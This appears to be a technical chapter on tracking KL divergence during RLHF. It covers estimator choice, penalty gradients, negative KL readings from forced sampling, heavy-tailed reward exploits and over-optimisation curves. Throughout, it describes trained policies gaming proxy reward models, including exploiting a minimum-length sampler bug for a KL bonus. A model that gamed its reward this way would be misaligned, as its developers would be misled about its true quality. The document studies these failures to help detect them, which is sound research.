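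The KL divergence per step and the KL divergence from the starting policy do not determine each other. For example, the KL divergence between two normal distributions with variance 1 is half the squared distance between their means. If the mean moves a hundred steps of 0.02 in the same direction, each step has a KL divergence of 0.0002 nats, but the KL divergence from the start reaches 2 nats, 10,000 times as much. If the steps alternate in direction, each still has a KL divergence of 0.0002 nats, but the mean returns to its starting point and the KL divergence from the start is zero.

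Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, plotted the KL divergence between successive policies and the divergence from the reference policy for the same runs. They trained Pythia models, a family of small open language models, to summarise Reddit posts. With a KL penalty, the divergence between successive policies stayed bounded, even in runs with a weaker penalty that eventually over-optimised. A flat curve for this divergence therefore doesn't rule out over-optimisation. When they replaced the penalty with an entropy bonus, the divergence between successive policies kept growing, including in runs that looked healthy early on. No single level of divergence from the reference signalled danger across all models. In the entropy runs, similar values accompanied severe over-optimisation at 2.8 billion parameters but no immediate collapse at 1 and 6.9 billion. Each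 setting had only one seed, so chance may explain part of this difference.

The penalty can also keep the reference curve flat. Lambert's *Lecture 10*, from a course based on the textbook, describes how early RLHF work set a target for the divergence and let a controller adjust $\beta$ by up to 2% per update to reach it. Under such a controller, the KL curve tends to settle near the target whatever the policy is learning, so the $\beta$ curve is more informative. Lambert also shows a run with an automatic checker and no penalty, and considers its curve healthy: the divergence rose and then fluctuated while the reward climbed. A very large KL value usually means a bug or a broken model.

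### Whole responses and single tokens

The divergence for a whole response is the expected sum of the divergences at its tokens:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

Some logs show this sum and others show the average per token, so a threshold from one setup may be meaningless in another. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ*, an older page of the TRL documentation, advises keeping the divergence between 0 and 10, and its example settings limit responses to 32 tokens. Ten nats over 32 tokens is 0.31 per token, but over 1,000 tokens it is 0.01. On a per-token curve, a reading of 10 would mean the policy typically gives its own tokens 22,000 times the probability the reference gives them.

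The summed KL also grows when responses get longer. In the WebGPT experiment by Singhal and colleagues, the mean length rose from 100 to 230 tokens. At a constant 0.05 nats per token, that growth alone would raise the sum from 5 to 11.5 nats. Plotting the sum, the per-token average and the mean length together shows which of them has changed.

### Three estimators

The trainer has to estimate the divergence from sampled responses, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{500}$ different responses of 100 tokens. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a blog post that many training libraries follow, compares three estimators. All of them use the ratio of the reference's probability to the policy's:

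$$u = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}, \qquad k_1 = -\log u, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log u)^2, \qquad k_3 = u - 1 - \log u$$

| Ratio $u$ | What the policy has done | $k_1$ | $k_2$ | $k_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Doubled the probability | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| 2 | Halved the probability | −0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |

The estimator $k_1$ is the difference in log-probabilities that the penalised reward uses. Its average is correct, but its positive and negative values largely cancel, so a small divergence is hard to distinguish from noise. $k_2$ is never negative and is much less noisy, but its average is slightly wrong. $k_3$ adds $u - 1$ to $k_1$. This leaves the mean unchanged, because $u$ averages 1 over samples from the policy. It also prevents negative values, because $\log u$ never exceeds $u - 1$.

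Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions. The spread in this table is the standard deviation of a single sample divided by the true divergence:

| True divergence | Spread of $k_1$ | Spread of $k_2$ | Spread of $k_3$ | Bias of $k_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 20 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.73 | 1.70 | 25% |

With 1,000 samples and a true divergence of 0.005 nats, the standard error is 63% of the true value for $k_1$ and 4.5% for $k_3$. At 0.5 nats, $k_3$ has almost no advantage. The choice of estimator therefore matters most for the curve between successive policies, where divergences are small.

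$k_3$ can become very large when the policy moves far from the reference. If the policy samples a token that the reference considers 1,000 times as likely, $k_3$ is 992 while $k_1$ is −6.9. The ratio for a whole response is the product of its token ratios, so it reaches such extremes more easily. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) compared the estimators on whole responses from diffusion language models, which do not write strictly from left to right, and found that $k_3$ made training unstable while $k_2$ gave smooth curves.

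*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) reduces the noise by Rao–Blackwellisation, which replaces a sampled quantity with its exact average where that is practical to compute. At each position of a sampled response, the estimator sums over the whole vocabulary instead of using only the sampled token. The estimate is unbiased and never noisier than $k_1$, but it requires both models' full next-token distributions, not just the probability each assigns to the sampled token.

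### The same estimators as a penalty

An estimator that gives a good curve may still make a bad penalty. The divergence depends on the policy in two ways, because the policy determines both which responses come up and what each of them contributes. Automatic differentiation of a sampled estimate covers only the second. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, work out the consequences. The correct gradient is

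$$\nabla D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[-\log u \;\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

Differentiating $k_2$ gives exactly the term in the brackets, even though $k_2$ is the biased estimator. Differentiating $k_1$ gives $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)$, which averages to zero because probabilities sum to one. Differentiating $k_3$ gives the gradient of the divergence with its two arguments swapped, from the reference to the policy. For language models, a loss computed token by token also ignores how each token affects the ones after it.

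A KL penalty that puts $k_1$ in the loss does not restrain the policy on average, even though the logged divergence and $\beta$ look plausible. In a small simulation by Tang and Munos, the divergence rose under this loss, probably because the updates were random drift. A short run with a much larger $\beta$ can test for this problem. If the KL curve does not fall, the penalty probably isn't working.

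In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested two estimators in two places. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on automatically checked mathematics problems, at penalty strengths from 0.05 to 1.

| Estimator and place | Expected gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| $k_1$ in the loss | Zero | Unstable in several runs |
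| $k_3$ in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
| $k_3$ in the loss | Biased | Stable |

The usual GRPO recipe, which puts $k_3$ in the loss, was stable but did worse than putting $k_1$ in the reward, which gives the correct gradient. With Qwen and $\beta = 0.05$, $k_1$ in the reward scored 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19% higher on college science questions, which were outside the training domain. With Llama, the relative gains were 16% on mathematics and 4% on science. These results support using the correct gradient, but they don't show which kind of question it helps with most.

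TRL's PPO trainer puts the KL penalty in the reward and estimates it with either $k_1$, the default, or $k_3$. Switching to $k_3$ for a smoother curve therefore also puts $k_3$ in the reward, the combination that collapsed in these experiments. It is safer to leave $k_1$ in the reward and compute $k_3$ separately for the plot.

### Negative readings

An average of $k_1$ can be negative, even though a true KL divergence never is. Early in a run, when the policy is close to the reference, chance alone will produce some negative values. A curve that stays below zero means the responses were not sampled from the distribution whose probabilities the trainer is using.

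Hugging Face lists a forced minimum length as one cause of negative KL estimates. The sampling software ignores the end-of-text token until the response is long enough. Suppose the policy gives that token a probability of 0.99, and the sampler instead picks a word to which the policy gives 0.005 and the reference 0.25. Then $k_1$ for that word is $\log(0.005/0.25) = -3.9$. At $\beta = 0.05$ the KL penalty adds 0.2 to the reward, and 20 such words add 3.9 points, more than many policies gain from the reward model in a whole run. The policy can increase this bonus by giving the end token even more probability while the sampler keeps ignoring it. Hugging Face warns that a policy can often exploit such a bug more easily than it can raise its reward-model score.

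Top-k sampling, which allows only the $k$ most likely tokens, can have a similar effect. The trainer uses the policy's original probabilities, but the sampler has removed the unlikely tokens and scaled up the probabilities of the rest. The recommended settings are plain sampling with no minimum length, no top-k and no top-p limit (a cut-off by cumulative probability). Even with these settings, differences between the sampling and training software can distort the reading.

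Plotting $k_3$ instead avoids negative values, but the estimate is still wrong. For the forced word above, $k_3$ is 45, which looks like a huge divergence. PyTorch's documentation warns that on tokens not sampled from the policy, $k_3$ stays non-negative but no longer estimates a KL divergence. A large gap between the averages of $k_1$ and $k_3$ on the same tokens is therefore a reason to check the sampling settings.

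### A rare response

Even a perfectly estimated average can hide a serious failure. Suppose 1% of the policy's responses turn into one particular text to which the reference gives a probability of $e^{-100}$, and the other 99% stay as they were. The divergence is then

$$0.01 \log\frac{0.01}{e^{-100}} + 0.99 \log 0.99 \approx 0.94 \text{ nats}$$

A policy can gain a lot of reward at a KL of only 0.94 nats, which most people would read as a policy that has barely moved. If about 1% of its samples are text that the reference model almost never produces, and the reward model gives that text a score of 1,000, the mean reward rises by about 10, while the KL penalty at $\beta = 0.05$ is less than 0.05.

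In practice the curve would vary from batch to batch rather than stay at 0.94. A batch of 64 responses has a 53% chance of containing no copy of the text, in which case the curve shows no sign of the failure. Each copy adds about 1.5 nats to the batch average. The failure therefore looks like a noisy KL curve with occasional spikes, and smoothing makes the curve low and steady.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

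How much reward a policy can buy this way depends on how common extreme scores are. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, made this precise. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, with $V$ the true value of a response and $X$ the reward model's error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

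$$\lim_{t \to \infty} e^{at}\, P(X > t) = \infty \quad \text{for every } a > 0$$

If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy exceeds the target while staying within the limit. If the heavy tail comes from the proxy's error and the true value is light-tailed, the proxy reward can grow without bound as the KL divergence goes to zero, while the true value ends up no higher than under the reference policy.

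The proof generalises the rare response. Choose a threshold $t$ and raise the probability of scoring above it to $c/t$. This adds at least about $c$ to the mean reward, and for large $t$ its cost in KL divergence is about

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(U > t)}$$

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the cost vanishes. With an exponential tail the two grow at the same rate, and the cost stays put. For $c = 10$:

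| Threshold $t$ | Share of responses above it | Cost if $P(U>t) = t^{-3}$ | Cost if $P(U>t) = e^{-t}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10 nats |

Kwa and colleagues prove that when tails are light, a bounded KL divergence allows only a bounded gain in reward. They also prove that if the error is also independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the true value without limit.

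The main objection is that real reward models may not have such tails. Kwa and colleagues looked for them in two open reward models. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model with the larger one, Starling 7B. The scores on the Llama responses looked roughly normal, but Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. Sampling can't settle the question, because a text with probability $e^{-100}$ will almost certainly not turn up in 16,000 draws, so they also searched directly for token sequences with high scores. The best one scored 2.24, compared with 0.33 for an ordinary response. Using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the mean reward by only about 0.02. They caution that a stronger search might find worse cases.

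The theorem also shows only that such policies exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely in practice that reward and divergence grow together. Capping the reward rules out the unbounded case. GRPO has a similar effect because it divides by the group's standard deviation, which limits any response's advantage to about 2.5 in a group of eight, whether its reward is 10 or 1,000.

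Light tails do not guarantee safety, though. Over-optimisation also occurs with ordinary reward models. Kwa and colleagues suspect this happens because error and true value are not independent, since features that earn undeserved reward are often ones people dislike.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, agree that common open reward models look light-tailed on familiar prompts, so they made the tails heavy by raising the size of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping its sign. This preserves the ranking but turns a 3 into 6,561 at the 8th power. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO and judged it with a stronger reward model. Under a KL penalty, the judge's score rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference. The experiment confirms that heavy tails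 are harmful, but it doesn't show that they occur naturally. It also doesn't reproduce the theorem's case, because the collapse happened as divergence grew, while the theorem concerns vanishing divergence.

Their remedy is to penalise the Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to large probability ratios:

$$D_\alpha(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1}\log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\alpha - 1}\right]$$

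The Rényi divergence approaches the KL divergence as $\alpha$ approaches 1. With $\alpha$ between 2 and 10, the judge's score typically rose and then levelled off. For the rare response above, the Rényi divergence with $\alpha = 2$ is about 91 nats, while the KL divergence is 0.94 nats. The plotted estimate still depends on sampling, because a batch without the rare response gives a value near zero.

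### Histograms and per-token plots

A histogram of the divergence by prompt shows variation between prompts that the average hides. The mean is 1 nat if every prompt has a divergence of 1 nat, but also if 1% of prompts have a divergence of 100 nats and the rest have zero. To estimate the divergence for each prompt in a fixed set, one samples several responses, sums $k_1$ over the tokens of each, and averages the sums. A logarithmic vertical axis keeps the few extreme prompts visible.

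If the strange text can follow any prompt, averaging within prompts dilutes it. One copy among eight responses raises that prompt's average by only 12 nats, so a second histogram should show individual responses, where the same copy appears at 95 nats. To have a 95% chance of including at least one example of something that happens in 1% of responses, the set needs about 300 responses. For something that happens in 0.1%, it needs about 3,000.

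Per-token plots show where in a response the policy has changed. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained on automatically checked mathematics problems. At each token of the trained model's responses, the team measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, which compares each distribution with their average. The distributions barely differed at more than 83% of positions for one version and more than 98% for the other. On average, the changes were largest near the start of a response and rose slightly again towards the end, but in individual responses they appeared anywhere.

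Inserting the trained model's tokens at these few positions while the base model wrote raised accuracy towards the trained model's level. The reverse swap lowered the trained model's accuracy to the base model's level. A per-token average of 0.02 nats may therefore match the value at hardly any individual token. In a 500-token response, it could come from ten tokens at 1 nat each and 490 at zero. These results don't settle whether training on human preferences changes equally few tokens, since a new tone or format could affect many more.

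Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, which keeps a few extreme tokens from dominating the plot. This bound also makes it a poor tool for finding rare exploits, because a token to which the reference policy assigns almost no probability looks much like one that is only unlikely. Colouring each token of a response by its $k_1$ value and reading the responses with the highest totals is a better way to find them.

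## Reward plotted against KL divergence

Plotting reward against KL divergence shows how much reward the policy has gained for each nat of divergence from the reference policy. Each checkpoint is a point, with its KL divergence on the horizontal axis and its average reward on the vertical axis, and a line joins the points in training order. The plot needs two lines, one for the proxy reward and one for the gold reward. In an over-optimised run, the proxy line keeps rising while the gold line peaks and then falls.

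All checkpoints should again answer the same prompts, and both rewards should be measured on the same responses. The KL divergence should be summed over each whole response, and each line should start from zero.

### Why the axis is often a square root

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that during PPO the reward model's score rose almost linearly with the square root of the KL divergence. The paper explains this by considering a small change to the policy, of size $\epsilon$. The divergence is zero at the reference policy and positive everywhere else, so near the reference the change increases it in proportion to $\epsilon^2$. The policy has not yet been optimised for the reward, so there is no reason to expect the reward to be at a peak or a trough there, and the same change alters it in proportion to $\epsilon$. The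 gain in reward is therefore proportional to the square root of the divergence, and doubling the gain requires four times the divergence.

For a single prompt, one can also work out the slope. The best policy at a given divergence is again the reference policy reweighted by $e^{\eta r}$. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reference policy's scores on that prompt, then for small $\eta$ the reward rises by about $\eta\sigma^2$ and the divergence by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\sigma^2$, so

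$$\Delta r \approx \sigma\sqrt{2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

When the scores follow a normal distribution, the relationship is exactly linear however far the policy has moved. A straight line therefore doesn't prove that the policy has changed only slightly, although the Anthropic team took it as a sign that this was true for most of their training.

The formula also gives an upper bound to compare with the proxy line. Suppose the reference policy's scores on a prompt have a standard deviation of 1.5, and the trained policy has gained 3 points at 8 nats. If the scores are normally distributed, the best possible gain at 8 nats is 6 points, and a gain of 3 points needs only 2 nats, so the other 6 were unnecessary. The bound does not hold for heavy-tailed rewards, where a policy can gain far more at the same divergence.

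### The 2022 over-optimisation curves

The standard two-line plot comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labels for so many measurements would have cost too much, so the OpenAI team used a reward model in place of human labellers. This gold model was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The team kept 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

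They then optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy in two ways. One was PPO without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which changes no weights: the policy writes $n$ responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. For best-of-$n$ the divergence follows from $n$ alone:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Best-of-2 sampling has a KL divergence of 0.19 nats from the reference policy, best-of-1,000 has 5.9 nats and best-of-60,000 has 10 nats. After the runs, the team scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1 and shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged 0.

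With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, two formulas fitted the gold lines:

$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

In both formulas, $\alpha$ sets how steeply the gold reward rises and $\beta$ how strongly it bends down, and their values differ between the two methods. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and its predictions held when they tested it up to $n = 60{,}000$. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, which contradicts the small-change argument, so it describes the later part of a run better than the start. Alternatives with a finite slope either extrapolated worse or needed another parameter. The proxy lines were roughly straight, but no simple formula fitted them well.

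With larger proxies, the gold reward peaked higher and at a greater KL divergence. In reinforcement learning, the same $\alpha$ fit every proxy size, and only $\beta$ fell as the proxies grew. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold reward, but making four passes over the same comparisons did not. Policy size made less difference. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less than the smaller one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

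Noise alone can open a gap between the proxy and gold reward lines without making the gold line fall. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Half of any gain in proxy reward is then noise, so the gold line rises half as fast as the proxy line but never falls. The gold line falls only if the proxy's errors get worse as the policy moves away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data.

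### Where the peaks lie

The gold reward peaks where the slope of its formula is zero. For reinforcement learning,

$$\frac{dR_{\mathrm{RL}}}{dd} = \alpha - \beta\log d - \beta = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d^*) = \beta d^*$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the gold reward peaks at 1.8 when $d^* = 4.5$, a KL divergence of about 20 nats. By 148 nats, the gold reward has fallen back to its starting value.

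For best-of-$n$, the condition $\alpha - 2\beta d = 0$ gives $d^* = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and a gold reward of $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the peak is at 6.25 nats, roughly the best of 1,400, with a gold reward of 1.25. (A caption in the paper labels $\alpha/(2\beta)$ as the maximum score, but it is the place where the maximum occurs.)

In reinforcement learning, the location of the peak is very sensitive to $\beta$. With $\alpha$ at 1, the peak is at 41 nats when $\beta$ is 0.35 and at 12 nats when $\beta$ is 0.45. The peak is also broad. In the first example, where the peak is at 20 nats, the gold reward at 10 or 40 nats is within 8% of its maximum, so a developer who stops at half or twice the ideal divergence loses little reward. This flatness also makes the decline hard to detect. The gold reward drops by only 0.13 between 20 and 40 nats. If gold scores have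 a standard deviation of 1, each checkpoint needs about 450 independent responses for that drop to be twice its standard error.

Gao and colleagues also used the formula to estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons during a run. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance of $d/k$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same, the final gold reward rises by $\beta d \log k$. In the example, two rounds would raise it from 1.8 to 3.0 at the same total distance. The estimate is an extrapolation, and it can't hold for many rounds, because each round then covers a distance near zero, where the formula is wrong.

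### The KL penalty as early stopping

In a separate set of runs, Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty. A stronger penalty made the run settle at a smaller divergence but did not measurably change the gold reward at a given divergence, so it acted like early stopping. It also raised the proxy reward at each divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold lines.

If this held generally, a developer could train once without a penalty, save checkpoints and keep the one with the best gold reward, instead of repeating the run at several penalty strengths. But the team warned that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO's clipping already makes the policy change more slowly, and they could not explain why clipping seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty. Shah and colleagues later found, on mathematics problems, that the way the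 penalty enters the update also matters, so results from one implementation cannot show whether this holds generally.

A KL penalty can also keep a policy from improving as far as it could. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies to write stories with online DPO, in which the current policy writes new pairs of responses and a judge model picks the better one. A 32-billion-parameter judge supplied the gold ratings on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points predicts ten wins for every loss. Lowering the penalty coefficient $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the best gold rating from 357 to 1,122, and the KL divergence at the best rating rose from about 0.06 to 0.9. The stronger penalty had held the policy well short of any peak in gold rating. The KL values are smoothed, and Raychev and colleagues do not use them to set a safe limit.

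### Equal KL, unequal optimisation

Two methods can reach the same KL divergence after different amounts of optimisation. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same gain. Lambert puts the ratio at about ten in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, another lecture from the textbook course. Best-of-$n$ stays close to the starting policy because its divergence grows only with the logarithm of $n$. In the PPO runs without a KL penalty, each update built on the last, and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

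Part of the KL divergence from the reference policy is unrelated to reward. A policy that switches to different synonyms increases its KL divergence without changing its reward, while a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour substantially. A KL threshold found with best-of-$n$ therefore does not carry over to PPO.

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model with DPO and compared it with ideal reweighting by $e^{\eta r}$. At an average KL divergence of 0.04 nats, DPO gained 0.021 points on a reward model that training had not used, while ideal reweighting would have gained 0.042. Both figures come from reweighting a fixed set of 32 responses per prompt, not from new responses.

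Gao and colleagues suggest comparing methods by plotting the gold reward against the proxy reward. PPO and best-of-$n$ looked much more alike on that plot. PPO at first needed more proxy reward than best-of-$n$ to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward then peaked higher.

Brown and colleagues compared two algorithms whose results largely overlapped on a plot of final proxy reward against KL, although their judge preferred one of them. If that preference is real, two runs can have the same proxy reward and KL and still differ in quality.

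### Over-optimisation in direct preference methods

DPO trains no separate reward model, so the plot has no ordinary proxy line, but the gold line can still rise and fall. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same difference in implicit rewards. They ran each method with seven values of $\beta$ and used GPT-4 to compare the summaries with those in the dataset.

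With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. The smallest models moved furthest from the reference model and began to over-optimise almost at once. IPO was the most resistant to over-optimisation, and with the largest model its win rate showed little or no decline. In the runs that allowed large divergences, the win rate usually peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data, so checkpoints saved only at the end of training would have missed the peak.

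Rafailov and colleagues fitted the logarithmic formula for reinforcement learning to these win rates, and its error was half that of a parabola in KL. A parabola in $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, which Gao and colleagues used for best-of-$n$, fitted about as well as the formula, so the data give no reason to prefer the logarithm.

Length explains only part of the decline. Adding a length correction to the objective of the 2.8-billion-parameter model changed the trade-off between win rate and divergence, but the win rate still fell at high divergence, perhaps more steeply. At low divergence, the corrected model did worse than the uncorrected one.

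The standard DPO curves were little help in predicting a decline in the win rate. For models of the same size, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward had a clear relationship with the win rate. The falling probability of the chosen responses was ambiguous too, because the win rate again rose before it declined when plotted against the square root of the drop in probability.

The preference pairs used in DPO training leave much of the policy undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, that are equally likely under the reference policy, and two labels that disagree about whether A is better than B. The DPO loss is lowest when A and B are equally likely. A policy can meet this condition by splitting its probability evenly between A and B, or by putting nearly all of it on C, which nobody has rated, and splitting the rest evenly.

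### A KL budget that depends on the data

How far a policy should move presumably depends on how many comparisons the reward model has learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, a September paper from MIT, propose a law for this. In their model, gold rewards are independent normal draws with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each possible response is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, no policy can gain more than

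$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The limit from $K$ is again the square-root relation. The limit from $M$ comes from picking the best of many candidates. On average, the largest of $m$ normal draws is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean, and $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses, of which a fraction $p$ are relevant. Aouad and colleagues prove that some choice of comparisons comes within a constant factor of this bound.

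They tested the dependence on $M$ with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The gold model labelled between 600 and 300,000 pairs of responses. For 128 new prompts, a fixed policy wrote 8,192 responses each, and the proxy selected among them by best-of-$n$ or reweighted them by $e^{\eta r}$. The team recorded the highest gold reward for each value of $M$ and fitted $a + b\,f(M)$ with four choices of $f$. For the smallest proxy with best-of-$n$ and noise-free labels, the share of variance explained ($R^2$) was:

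| $f(M)$ | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| $\sqrt{\log M}$ | 0.992 |
| $\log M$ | 0.990 |
| $\sqrt{M}$ | 0.803 |
| $M$ | 0.571 |

The fit was also good for the larger proxies, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.97 without label noise and between 0.947 and 0.963 with it. The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, but they separate $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$ less well, because a 500-fold increase in data raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. With the smallest proxy and noisy labels, $\log M$ fitted slightly better. The team enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest set covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. The fits therefore cannot separate the benefit of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts.

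Aouad and colleagues advise setting the budget in proportion to $\log(pM)$. A smaller budget leaves information in the comparisons unused, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. Ten times as many comparisons would justify only about 2.3 more nats. The advice is hard to turn into an exact limit because nobody can measure $p$ directly. With 300,000 comparisons, $\log(pM)$ is 12.6 nats if $p$ is 1 and 8 nats if $p$ is 0.01. PPO uses KL less efficiently than the methods in the experiment, so neither figure should serve as a cut-off for a PPO run.

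The law describes a plateau in the attainable gain, not a decline. The proof assumes that the proxy is the best possible estimate of the gold reward given the comparisons, which real proxies are not. Under that assumption, the two rewards are equal on average for any policy, so over-optimisation cannot occur. The experiments also leave unclear whether the gold reward falls or levels off after its peak, because the fits use only the highest point of each gold curve. The paper plots full curves for four dataset sizes but reports no measure of any decline. The experiments used no human labels and trained no policy on the rewards.

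### Supplying the gold line

The proxy line can be plotted from the training log, but it does not show the peak by itself. In the example above, the proxy reward's trend does not change at 20 nats.

A policy can lose accuracy even when its KL divergence is small. In the legal experiment by Sahoo and Shenk, the logged KL was 0.007 at step 45, by which point accuracy had fallen by 17 points. Even if that reading is an average per token, as in most GRPO logs, it comes to only about 2 nats for a 256-token response.

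Several sources can supply the gold line:

| Source | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons | Hundreds per checkpoint | Slow, and people make mistakes |
| Larger reward model | One scoring pass per response | May share the proxy's errors |
| Reward model trained on held-out comparisons | Fewer comparisons left for the proxy | Same labellers and similar data |
| Language-model judge | Two calls per pair, one in each order | Biases such as a preference for length |

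Suppose the policy's win rate against its starting model falls from 60% to 55% between two checkpoints. For that fall to be twice its standard error, each checkpoint needs about 800 human comparisons, or 4,000 for five checkpoints. At two minutes per comparison and $15 an hour, the wages come to about $2,000. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for simulating human feedback, aimed for that average hourly pay for its own crowdworkers. The delay may be a bigger obstacle than the money, since training can continue well past these checkpoints before the results arrive.

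Even a few human evaluations can reveal that a policy has become worse during training. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), people rated an ordinary PPO policy higher at step 79 than at the start but much lower by step 158, while the proxy reward kept rising. These two checkpoints show that the last one was not the best, but they are too few to locate the peak.

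People can also help before training starts. Choi and colleagues take existing responses with at least two human ratings each and calculate how the average rating would change if a policy shifted towards responses with high proxy scores. For small divergences the gain is

$$\Delta g \approx A d + B d^2, \qquad A = \sqrt{2}\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(g, r)}{\sigma_r}$$

where $g$ is the human rating, $r$ the proxy score and $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation. (The paper writes $d$ for the divergence itself, not its square root.) This is the best-of-$n$ formula with $A = \alpha$ and $B = -\beta$. On rated summaries, translations and stories, including $B$ reduced the average prediction error by 6% to 34% compared with using $A$ alone, though the smallest reduction could be due to chance. For 300 responses that already have one rating, the method needs only 300 more.

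The forecast covers divergences only up to 0.10 nats, which even best-of-2 exceeds, so it cannot predict a peak at 20 nats. Choi and colleagues also warn against reading a negative $B$ as a sign of eventual collapse. The forecast can still reveal a bad proxy, since an $A$ near or below zero means the policy has nothing to gain from the first steps.

### Whether a gold reward model can stand in for people

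Researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this imitates reality, where human preferences are too complex for the proxy to capture fully. The comparison is reasonable for capacity, but people also differ from a large reward model in other ways.

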